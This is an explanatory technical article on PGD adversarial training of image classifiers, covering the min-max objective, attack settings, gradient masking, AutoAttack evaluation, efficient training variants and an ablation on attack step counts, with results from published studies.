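# How the training-time attack shapes robustness in PGD adversarial training

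## The min-max objective, the PGD attack and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, harder to fool. A network that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly can still fail on an *adversarial example*, a photograph whose pixels someone has changed by amounts too small for a person to notice in order to make the network give the wrong label. In adversarial training, an attack alters each batch of training images before the network is updated, so that the network does badly on them. The network then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. The attack runs again on every batch because the changes that fool the network vary as it learns. In most research the attack is some version of projected gradient descent (PGD).

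### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard mathematical form. Let x be an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Let δ be the change the attack makes and S the set of changes it may make. Training then looks for

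$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where the expectation is an average over the data D. The inner maximization holds the network fixed and searches for the allowed change that hurts it most on this image: that is the attack. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to bring down the average loss on the altered images, and that is training. S is usually an ℓ∞ ball, which means that each pixel value may move by at most ε, the perturbation budget, whatever the other pixels do. The usual budget of 8/255 lets a pixel on the familiar 0–255 scale move eight levels up or down.

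If training could compute the inner maximum exactly, a small enough objective would guarantee that no allowed change could raise the loss enough to flip a label. But finding that maximum is NP-hard (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*), so training uses an altered image found by a fast, approximate search. The loss that training minimizes is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The gap between the two depends on the attack, so the attack's design can affect the finished model.

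The outer minimization is approximate too. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at a true inner maximum can be used to reduce the outer loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's smoothness condition, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

### One PGD step, and one pixel

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. PGD takes K smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

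$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(k)},\, y)\big)\Big)$$

Taking the sign discards the gradient's size, so a pixel that weakly affects the loss moves as far as one that strongly affects it. This suits an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each pixel separately, so moving one pixel less does not let another move further. The clip is the projection in "projected gradient descent". It returns any pixel that has left its allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. Implementations also keep the image within valid pixel values.

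Suppose a pixel has value 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. The attack can change it to any value from 92 to 108. In this example, the random start puts it at 105.

1. The gradient is positive, so the pixel moves to 107.
2. The gradient is positive again. The step leads to 109, outside the range, and the clip brings it back to 108.
3. The other pixels have moved as well, and the gradient here has turned negative. The pixel drops to 106.

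The same thing happens to all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image at once. With these settings, a value needs four steps to move from its original level to the edge of its range, and eight to cross the whole range.

### What the designer can change

The table lists common training settings for the budget of 8/255 and some alternatives that researchers have tried. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

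| Choice | Common setting | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random point within the budget | The original image, or the image plus faint noise |
| Restarts | None | Several starts, keeping the most damaging result |
| Number of steps, K | 7 or 10 | One step (FGSM), or many more |
| Step size, α | 2/255 | Larger steps when K is small |
| Budget, ε | 8/255 for every image | A budget that rises during training or differs by image |
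| Loss to maximize | Cross-entropy | A gap between class scores, or a change in the prediction |
| Stopping rule | Run all K steps | Stop soon after the label flips |
| Example weights | Equal | More weight on images that the attack flips easily |

Weights strictly belong to the outer minimization, but several methods compute them from the attack's progress, so here they count as part of the attack's design. Training usually skips restarts because, as Mądry and colleagues reasoned, every image gets a new random start each time it is used.

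One variant recurs often enough to need its own definition. TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, adds to the ordinary loss on the unaltered image a penalty for any change in the prediction when the image changes:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta\in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

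Here f(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities, CE is cross-entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The coefficient β, written 1/λ in the original paper, sets the weight of robustness against accuracy on unaltered images.

### Why the test needs its own attack

A training attack has to use little computation, because each of its K steps adds a forward and a backward pass through the network to every update. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training. A test attack runs once, on a finished model, so it can use more steps, restarts and a choice of losses.

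The training attack supplies useful examples for the model to learn from, while the test attack estimates *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. This estimate is an upper limit. If an attack finds a misclassified version of an image within the budget, the model is not robust on that image, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. When two attacks give different figures for the same model at the same budget, the lower figure is therefore closer to the truth.

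A network can lower its training loss by becoming stable across the whole allowed region, or by changing so that the training attack no longer finds the high-loss points that remain. The training loss falls in both cases, so it can't show which one occurred. Mądry and colleagues saw the second when they trained on FGSM at large budgets. The networks fitted the FGSM images but showed no resistance to PGD. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) traces such collapses in single-step training to the narrow set of directions that one step explores.

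Multi-step training can fail less noticeably, through *gradient masking*, in which the model's gradients no longer guide the attack usefully. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on some form of gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. PGD adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on it, but this finding does not extend to every later variant.

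Masking can arise from nothing more than large logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of the cross-entropy, with z for the logits and p for the probabilities:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

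When the network gives the correct class a probability p_y close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0 and the expression shrinks towards zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient still works, but a pixel does not move if the computer rounds its gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by a constant can cause this without changing any of the network's decisions. In one model that Croce and Hein tested, a strong gradient attack on the cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.67%, compared with 81.30% on unaltered images. A closely related attack, using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, cut accuracy to 41.16%.

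Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- a one-step attack does better than a multi-step one;
- an attack without access to gradients does better than one with it;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

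They warn that the list may not catch every case. Milder masking shows up only when a stronger attack gives a much lower robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues trained a very large network with MART, a relative of TRADES that treats misclassified examples differently, and measured 71.08% robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack but 60.63% with a stronger set of attacks. TRADES itself can mask gradients under some settings, according to the literature review in *Auto-ART* (2026). GAIRAT weights examples by how easily PGD makes the model misclassify them. Its robust accuracy fell from about 54% to 44% when Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, rescaled its logits during the attack.

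### The attacks used for testing

PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps, normally on the cross-entropy, but other settings, such as the step size and the number of random starts, vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues used a step size of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255), whereas the GAIRAT evaluation used a step size of a quarter of the budget, about 0.008, and a single random start. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran 20 steps from three random starts and kept the worst result for each image. PGD-20 scores from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable, and a gap of a point or so between them means little.

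PGD+ is a more intensive version of PGD, with 40 steps of size 0.01 and five random restarts. Hitaj and colleagues count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly at all 200 resulting iterations.

The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss replaces the cross-entropy with a difference of logits, the best wrong class minus the correct one:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = -z_y + \max_{i\neq y} z_i$$

The CW loss is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image, so maximizing it pushes the network directly toward a wrong classification. In this literature, "CW" in a results table usually means PGD run on this loss, often for 30 steps, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports it this way alongside PGD-20. Unlike cross-entropy, the CW loss does not saturate, but it still depends on the scale of the logits. If the correct class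 has a logit of 5 and the next two have logits of 3 and 1, the loss is −2; multiplying all the logits by ten makes it −20.

Croce and Hein removed that dependence with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the same difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. In the example it is −2/4 = −0.5 at either scale. They built the loss into AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning by hand:

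- APGD-CE, a version of PGD on the cross-entropy that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, returning each time to the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR, the same search on a DLR loss, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes.
- Targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label.
- Square Attack, a random search of 5,000 queries that uses no gradients, so masking cannot mislead it in the usual way.

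An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On typical adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the second attack alone lowers robust accuracy nearly as much as the full ensemble. For the TRADES network of Zhang and colleagues, the four attacks individually leave 55.28%, 53.10%, 53.45% and 59.43% robust accuracy, and the ensemble leaves 53.08%. The other three attacks are included in case the second fails on a particular model.

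Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. Robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' approach, and from 56.43% to 53.08% for TRADES. Thirteen models lost more than ten points, including one that fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. So a loss of about three points is ordinary for sound adversarial training, while a loss of ten or more suggests that the original test was flawed.

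### Data, networks and the choice of checkpoint

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. The usual networks are ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, and the larger Wide ResNets, whose names give their depth and width. WRN-28-10 has 28 layers, each ten times the standard width, and 36 million parameters, while WRN-70-16 has 267 million. Larger networks reach higher robust accuracy under the same attack, so a method can appear better than another only because it was tested on a larger network.

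Making a model more robust also lowers its *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. When Zhang and colleagues raised β in TRADES from 1 to 6, robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 49.14% to 56.61% and clean accuracy fell from 88.64% to 84.92%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack at 8/255. They average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust model has 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. With ordinary training, the same or similar architectures average 7.6 points higher in clean accuracy.

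The choice of when to stop training can change robust accuracy as much as a new method does. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) ran standard PGD training on CIFAR-10 and tracked robust accuracy on test images. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They also found this pattern, called *robust overfitting*, in TRADES, on other datasets and under gentler learning-rate schedules. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes early stopping and averaging weights over training as only partial remedies.

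Papers therefore report a "best" checkpoint, a "last" checkpoint, or both. Comparing one paper's best with another's last can produce an eight-point gap even when the methods are equally robust. Rice and colleagues showed that such a comparison had made TRADES look like a large advance over plain PGD training, which matched its robust accuracy when stopped at its own best checkpoint. Gowal and colleagues later stopped both methods early on the same network and found TRADES ahead by about one point (51.91% to 50.80%), so some of the advantage seems to be real.

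Picking the best checkpoint by its test-set score leaks test information into model selection, but the effect seems small. Rice and colleagues instead picked a checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images. The ResNet-18 they selected had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

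## Madry's 2017 recipe: multi-step attacks from random starting points

Earlier work had mostly treated the inner maximization as intractable and used a single FGSM step. Madry and colleagues argued that PGD solves it well enough if the attack takes several steps from a random point within the perturbation budget. Their CIFAR-10 settings became the default that later papers modify.

### Many maxima with similar losses

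Madry and colleagues first examined how the loss varies within the perturbation budget. For individual images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, they ran PGD 20 times, each from a new uniformly random point in the ℓ∞ ball. The loss levelled off after a few steps and reached similar final values across runs, especially on CIFAR-10. They then took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random points per image. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, without outliers. This pattern held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but the adversarially trained ones had much lower losses.

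Runs from different random starting points ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, in directions nearly at right angles to one another. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The ball therefore seems to contain many separate maxima with similar loss.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order attack, meaning that no other attack that relies only on gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima. They accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist, but thought these would be hard to find with gradient methods. A network that resists PGD should therefore resist all first-order attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with realistic computing power.

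All 100,000 runs used the same loss function and update rule, so they show only that PGD's final loss hardly depends on its starting point. A different gradient method might still reach a higher loss.

The loss also does not always determine the predicted label. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the predicted label depends on which class has the highest probability. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.40 at two points in the ball, so the cross-entropy is 0.92 at both. At the first point, the nine other classes share the remaining 0.60 equally, and the network is right. At the second, one wrong class has 0.45, and the network is wrong. An attack can therefore reach the usual loss and still miss a misclassification elsewhere in the ball.

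### The settings and the results

Mądry and colleagues trained with these settings:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, ε | 0.3 on a 0–1 scale | 8 on a 0–255 scale |
| Steps, K | 40 | 7 |
| Step size, α | 0.01 | 2 |
| Start | Random point within the budget | Random point within the budget |
| Restarts | None | None |
| Network | Two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer | A ResNet, and a version with layers ten times as wide |

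On CIFAR-10, the attack takes seven steps but would need eight to move a pixel across its whole allowed range, so the final image can depend partly on the starting point.

The clearest evidence for using several steps comes from the wide CIFAR-10 network, which they trained in three ways and then attacked. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly:

| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
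|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| On FGSM images | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On PGD-7 images | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The FGSM-trained network did better on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, even though FGSM is supposed to make images harder to classify. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to *label leaking*, in which the network can overfit to the restricted set of changes that FGSM produces. At smaller budgets, the loss is often close to linear across the ball. When it is, FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD and is a reasonable training attack.

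PGD training needs a large enough network. When Madry and colleagues trained very small networks on PGD images, the networks predicted the same class for every image, even though ordinary training had worked for them. On CIFAR-10, widening the network raised PGD-20 accuracy from 43.7% to 45.8%.

The paper's main results were 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST, against a 100-step attack with 20 restarts, and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, as shown in the table.

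### How the figures fared under later attacks

Mądry and colleagues also released networks trained this way and invited other researchers to attack them. Two public leaderboards, *mnist challenge* (2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (2017), recorded the results. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, later attacked both networks with MultiTargeted, a form of PGD that uses other losses in place of the cross-entropy, and Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on them. These are the robust accuracies, in per cent:

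| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One PGD run on the cross-entropy | 92.52 (100 steps) | 47.04 (20 steps) |
| The same with random restarts | 89.62 (50 restarts) | 45.21 (10 restarts) |
| MultiTargeted | 88.36 | 44.03 |
| AutoAttack | 88.50 | 44.04 |

The best attack on the MNIST leaderboard, from August 2021, reduced the network's accuracy to 88.00%. Four years of attempts had lowered it by less than two points from the 50-restart result. Several models that now rank far above Mądry's CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench owe part of their lead to training on tens of millions of synthetic images.

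The networks held up better than the conjecture that PGD is a universal first-order adversary. MultiTargeted, which also uses gradients, found adversarial examples that PGD on the cross-entropy had missed. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that switching between the cross-entropy and a logit-based loss within one run lowers robust accuracy by about another percentage point on average.

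PGD does not always find the highest cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes on both of Mądry's networks. Each time, the loss levelled off below the value APGD reached by adjusting its step size during the run. So the attack's fixed step size partly caused the plateaus Mądry and colleagues saw.

On MNIST, the gradient-free Square Attack left 88.56% accuracy, while the two APGD attacks each left 90.57%. The conjecture did not cover gradient-free attacks, but the result shows that accuracy under gradient attacks can overstate robustness. The network's first layer may explain the difference. Mądry and colleagues found that it used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so it acted as a set of thresholds on pixel brightness. A pixel below all the thresholds has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero.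 PGD then has no gradient to follow for that pixel, but a random search can still push it over a threshold. A random start can do the same, which may be why restarts helped so much on this network.

### Where the attack starts

Without the random start, PGD is the basic iterative method, an older attack that alters an image the same way every time it runs on a given network. With a uniform random start and a budget of 8/255, pixels begin an average of four levels from their original values.

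*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) traces the random start to Tramèr and colleagues (2017), who added noise before an FGSM step to attack networks with masked gradients. If the gradient at the original image is misleading, the gradient a short distance away may be more useful.

TRADES cannot start at the original image. At δ = 0 the two predictions that it compares are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum, its gradient is zero and the attack would never move. Implementations usually add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on a 0–1 scale, about a quarter of one level on the 0–255 scale. Close to the original image,

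$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta, \qquad \nabla_\delta\,\mathrm{KL} \approx F\,\delta$$

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the pixels. Halving the noise halves the gradient, but PGD uses only the sign, so the first step has its full size however faint the noise is. Its direction depends on the random draw. With the cross-entropy, noise this faint barely changes the gradient, and the attack behaves almost as if it had started at the original image.

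In single-step training the start can make a large difference, because the attack has no later steps in which to correct its course. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18 and the same schedule, three times each. Some of them bear directly on the start:

| Training attack | Start | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Training time (minutes) |
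|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Original image | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 33 |
| FGSM-RS | Random, within the budget | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | Random, from a range wider than the budget | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 32 |
| FGSM-PGI | Based on gradients from earlier in training | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 44 |
| PGD with weight averaging | Standard PGD | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 117 |

The large spread for FGSM-RS indicates that a random start makes the collapse of single-step training less likely but does not rule it out. Plain FGSM scored 37%, while Mądry's FGSM-trained network scored zero. The gap probably arose because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images and so avoided the worst of the collapse. The table does not isolate the effect of the start, because the methods also differ in other ways, such as N-FGSM's adjusted step size.

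There is less evidence that random starts help in multi-step training. Pan and Yao vary the start only in single-step methods, and *SORA* (2026) uses random starts for both its 2-step and its 10-step PGD training without testing an alternative. An attack with seven or ten steps can cross most of the allowed range and recomputes its gradient at each step, so the start should matter less. The random start adds almost no computation, so it is worth keeping, but the case for its benefit in multi-step training rests mainly on Mądry's original argument.

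### Why restarts are for testing

With a single start, each training update takes K + 1 gradient computations per image, K for the attack and one for the weights. With R restarts, it takes RK + 1, plus a forward pass for each restart to find the worst result. For PGD-7, ten restarts would raise the number of gradient computations per image from 8 to 71.

Testing a model on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with 20 attack steps from each of ten starting points, takes two million gradient computations. One epoch of PGD-7 training, a single pass through the 50,000 training images, takes 400,000. The test therefore takes as much computation as five epochs, and training usually runs for dozens or hundreds.

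Training also gains less from restarts than testing does. If nearly all starting points lead to similar losses, as in Mądry's experiments, the altered image with the highest loss out of ten is barely more useful for training than the first, and each image gets a new random starting point in the next epoch anyway. In a test, each image counts as either right or wrong, so a slightly higher loss can change the result for an image close to the decision boundary.

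Restarts lower the score by varying amounts. On the MNIST leaderboard, 50 restarts lowered it by 2.9 points. On CIFAR-10, the ten-restart entry is 1.8 points below the single run, but different people submitted the two entries and may have used different settings. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a public copy of the CIFAR-10 network and found that ten restarts lowered accuracy only from 45.84% to 45.53%.

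Random restarts can strengthen a PGD attack without changing how models rank. When *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) ran PGD from three random starts per image, the attacks succeeded more often on all four datasets, but the order of the models stayed the same. Choosing better starting points can strengthen an attack more than adding random ones. On the MNIST leaderboard, a PGD attack that chose its starts to make the network's outputs differ widely reduced accuracy to 88.13%, compared with 89.62% for 50 random restarts.

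### Carrying the perturbation over

A random start discards the perturbation the attack found last time. Two methods from 2019 instead reuse earlier perturbations, so training needs fewer gradient computations for the same number of updates.

Shafahi and colleagues call theirs "free" adversarial training. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also supply the gradient for the pixels at almost no extra cost. Their method uses both:

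1. Set δ to zero once, at the beginning of training.
2. Run the current batch, altered by δ, through the network and compute both gradients in one backward pass.
3. Update the weights, move δ by a full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch has had m passes, then keep δ and go on to the next batch.

To keep the total number of updates constant, they divide the number of epochs by m. The weights change after every step of the attack, so δ is always one update behind the network. δ also carries over from one batch to the next, so the first pass on each new batch, which is one update in eight when m = 8, uses changes computed for different images.

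On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7 training. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was slightly higher than that of PGD-7 training, at 46.82% to 45.84%. Under AutoAttack, however, Croce and Hein measured 41.47% for free training and 44.04% for Mądry's network, a deficit of more than two points that did not show up under PGD-20.

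The results in Pan and Yao's benchmark are similar. Free training scored 44.34% under AutoAttack and plain PGD training scored 44.33%, but PGD with weight averaging reached 50.49%. They say every method used weight averaging, yet their results list PGD both with and without it. If free training did use it, the fair comparison is with the 50.49% result, which is about six points higher.

The saving still matters for large datasets. Shafahi and colleagues trained a robust classifier on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, in two days on four GPUs, whereas earlier efforts had used 53 and 128 GPUs. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used free training to adversarially train 36 architectures.

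Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, save each image's perturbation and start the next epoch's attack from it. This works because the network changes little between epochs, so a perturbation that fooled it in one epoch usually still fools it in the next. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch over ten epochs raised the loss as much as a fresh 12-step attack.

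ATTA reuses perturbations from earlier epochs, but training normally crops and flips each image at random, so a saved perturbation no longer lines up with the next version of the image. ATTA therefore reverses the crop and flip before saving. Without this correction, robust accuracy for the one-step version fell from 50.96% to 42.55%. The network also changes quickly early in training, which makes old perturbations useless, so on CIFAR-10 ATTA discards them every ten epochs and starts again from small random ones.

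ATTA with one step per epoch reached 50.96% accuracy under PGD-20 after 134 minutes of training, and ATTA with ten steps reached 54.33% after 690 minutes. Standard PGD-10 training reached 47.07% after 2,027 minutes. The time saving is credible, but the robustness gain may come from the training schedule instead. ATTA trained for 40 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 30, while the PGD baseline used the settings its creators recommended. Ending training ten epochs after the first cut avoids much of the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described. When Zheng and colleagues applied ATTA to TRADES, whose published results already benefited from early stopping, ten-step ATTA gained only 0.7 points. They did not test against AutoAttack, which appeared a few months later.

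FGSM-PGI, near the top of Pan and Yao's results, shows that reusing information from earlier in training can produce models that stay robust under AutoAttack. It came within 0.6 points of weight-averaged PGD and took 38% as long. But on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more and larger images than CIFAR-10, it needed 18.6 GB of memory, four times as much as PGD.

The same idea is also used beyond image classifiers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses an attack to train a method for interpreting a language model's weights. The attack tries to raise the method's reconstruction error. It keeps one set of perturbations throughout training and takes three steps on each batch. For evaluation, the attack starts afresh on every batch and takes more steps, because the persistent perturbations might have become stuck at a poor local maximum during training. In that case, the adversarial loss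 could be low only because the attack was weak.

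## How many steps, and how large: the 2020 DeepMind ablation

Mądry and colleagues attacked each CIFAR-10 training image with seven steps of 2/255. Gowal and colleagues, at DeepMind, later trained the same network with attacks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 10 and 16 steps and compared the results. This kind of experiment, called an ablation, normally varies one part of a method to measure its contribution, but here the step size α changed along with the number of steps K.

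### The experiment

The network was a WRN-28-10, trained on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255. Gowal and colleagues set the step size by a formula:

$$\alpha = \max\left(\frac{1.25\,\varepsilon}{K},\; 0.007\right)$$

For attacks of up to five steps, the first term is larger, and the steps add up to 1.25ε, or ten levels on the 0–255 scale. From six steps on, α stays at 0.007, about 1.8 levels. The DeepMind team ran the whole series twice, once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images from a larger collection, labelled by an ordinary classifier. They tested with APGD and MultiTargeted attacks of 100 and 200 steps with several restarts, so masking is unlikely to have inflated the scores much.

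In the table, α and Kα are in levels on the 0–255 scale and accuracies are in per cent:

| K | α | Kα | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 70.31 | 33.48 | 76.64 | 41.79 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 87.84 | 47.75 | 92.34 | 53.93 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 87.98 | 47.91 | 91.80 | 55.49 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 14.3 | 86.32 | 50.05 | 90.99 | 57.93 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
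| 16 | 1.8 | 28.6 | 85.90 | 51.31 | 90.73 | 58.87 |

When training on CIFAR-10 alone, increasing the attack from one step to two adds 14 points of robust accuracy. Going from two steps to sixteen adds another 3.6 points, most of it between four and eight. Gowal and colleagues put the gain from four to eight at 2.59 points in their text, but the accuracies they report differ by 2.14. Clean accuracy falls as the attack gets longer. With the extra data, it falls steadily from 92.34% at two steps to 90.73% at sixteen. Without the extra data, it varies by about 1.2 points between identical runs, so only the general direction is clear.

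### Gains, noise and cost

The smallest gains in the table are close to the random variation between runs. Gowal and colleagues trained the ten-step network ten times, and its robust accuracy varied by ±0.23 points, presumably one standard deviation. For every other row they trained two networks, kept the one that scored higher on 1,024 held-out images, and tested only that one. The better of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.13 points here. Choosing between the two networks this way probably raised the reported accuracy by less than that, because the worse run will sometimes score higher on so few images.

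Going from ten steps to sixteen gained 0.51 points, or about 0.38 after the largest plausible correction for selection. That is roughly two standard deviations, but only one network was tested. With the extra data, the gain was 0.46 points, compared with a spread of 0.25. Both results are gains, so a small real benefit is likely, but its size is uncertain.

The gain in robust accuracy from eight steps to ten is better supported on CIFAR-10 alone, where it is 0.75 points, more than three times the spread. The true gain may be slightly larger, because the selection favoured the eight-step network. With the extra data, the gain falls to 0.48 points. Going from two steps to four raised robust accuracy by only 0.16 points without the extra data but by 1.56 with it, and the experiment does not show why.

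Sixteen steps need 17 gradient computations per image at each update, compared with 11 for ten steps, so training takes about 55% more computation to gain about half a point. In the same study, averaging the network's weights over training added 1.4 points with almost no extra computation. Gowal and colleagues kept ten steps for their other experiments and wrote in a footnote that longer attacks had brought no significant improvement.

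### How far the attack can move a pixel

K steps of size α move a pixel by at most Kα, and the allowed interval is 2ε wide, which is 16 intensity levels at the usual budget. If Kα is smaller than 2ε, an attack with a random start cannot move every pixel to every allowed value.

Suppose the loss is highest when a certain pixel sits at the upper edge of its interval. Mądry's seven steps of two levels cover 14 levels. A pixel that starts within two levels of the lower edge can't reach the upper edge, and with a uniform random start this happens to one pixel in eight. Ten steps of two levels cover 20, so every pixel can reach the upper edge, even if it starts at the lower one and takes one step in the wrong direction.

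In the DeepMind series, the attacks with one, two and four steps all cover ten levels, so three in eight pixels start too far from the edge they need to reach. With eight steps the share drops to about one in nine, and with ten or sixteen it is zero. Beyond two steps, the largest gain came between four and eight, where the attack both computed more gradients and could move pixels further, so the two effects can't be separated from the table. Training a network with four steps of 4/255 would help separate them, because that attack is short but can cross the whole interval. Training one with eight steps of 1.25/255 would also help, because that attack computes more gradients but still covers only ten levels. The formula for α rules out both combinations.

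Step size also limits precision. If the most damaging value for a pixel lies inside the interval, the pixel eventually jumps back and forth across that value and can finish almost a full step away. Smaller steps let the pixel finish closer but move it less each time, so a very small α needs a large K.

The same arithmetic applies to an ℓ2 budget, which limits the overall length of the change to the image. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) used ImageNet networks trained with three steps of 2ε/3, which add up to 2ε, the diameter of the ℓ2 ball.

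### Why very short attacks can fail

If the loss were exactly linear across the ℓ∞ ball, a single FGSM step would reach the highest loss in the ball. When the loss curves, the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the loss further away, and a long step can overshoot a peak. Training then lowers the loss only where the step lands, and the network can achieve this by making the loss curve even more sharply, without removing the peak. An attack that takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one can follow the curve and find the peak.

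Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured this curvature. At the original image x, the loss and its gradient give a linear prediction of the loss everywhere else in the ball. Their measure is the largest error of that prediction:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \Big| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x) \Big|$$

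They searched for the maximum with a separate 50-step attack. The network, dataset and budget were the same as in the DeepMind ablation, and the two teams shared several members. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under a MultiTargeted attack:

| K in training | Typical size of γ | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70 | 45.91 |
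| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20 | 46.03 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78 | 46.14 |

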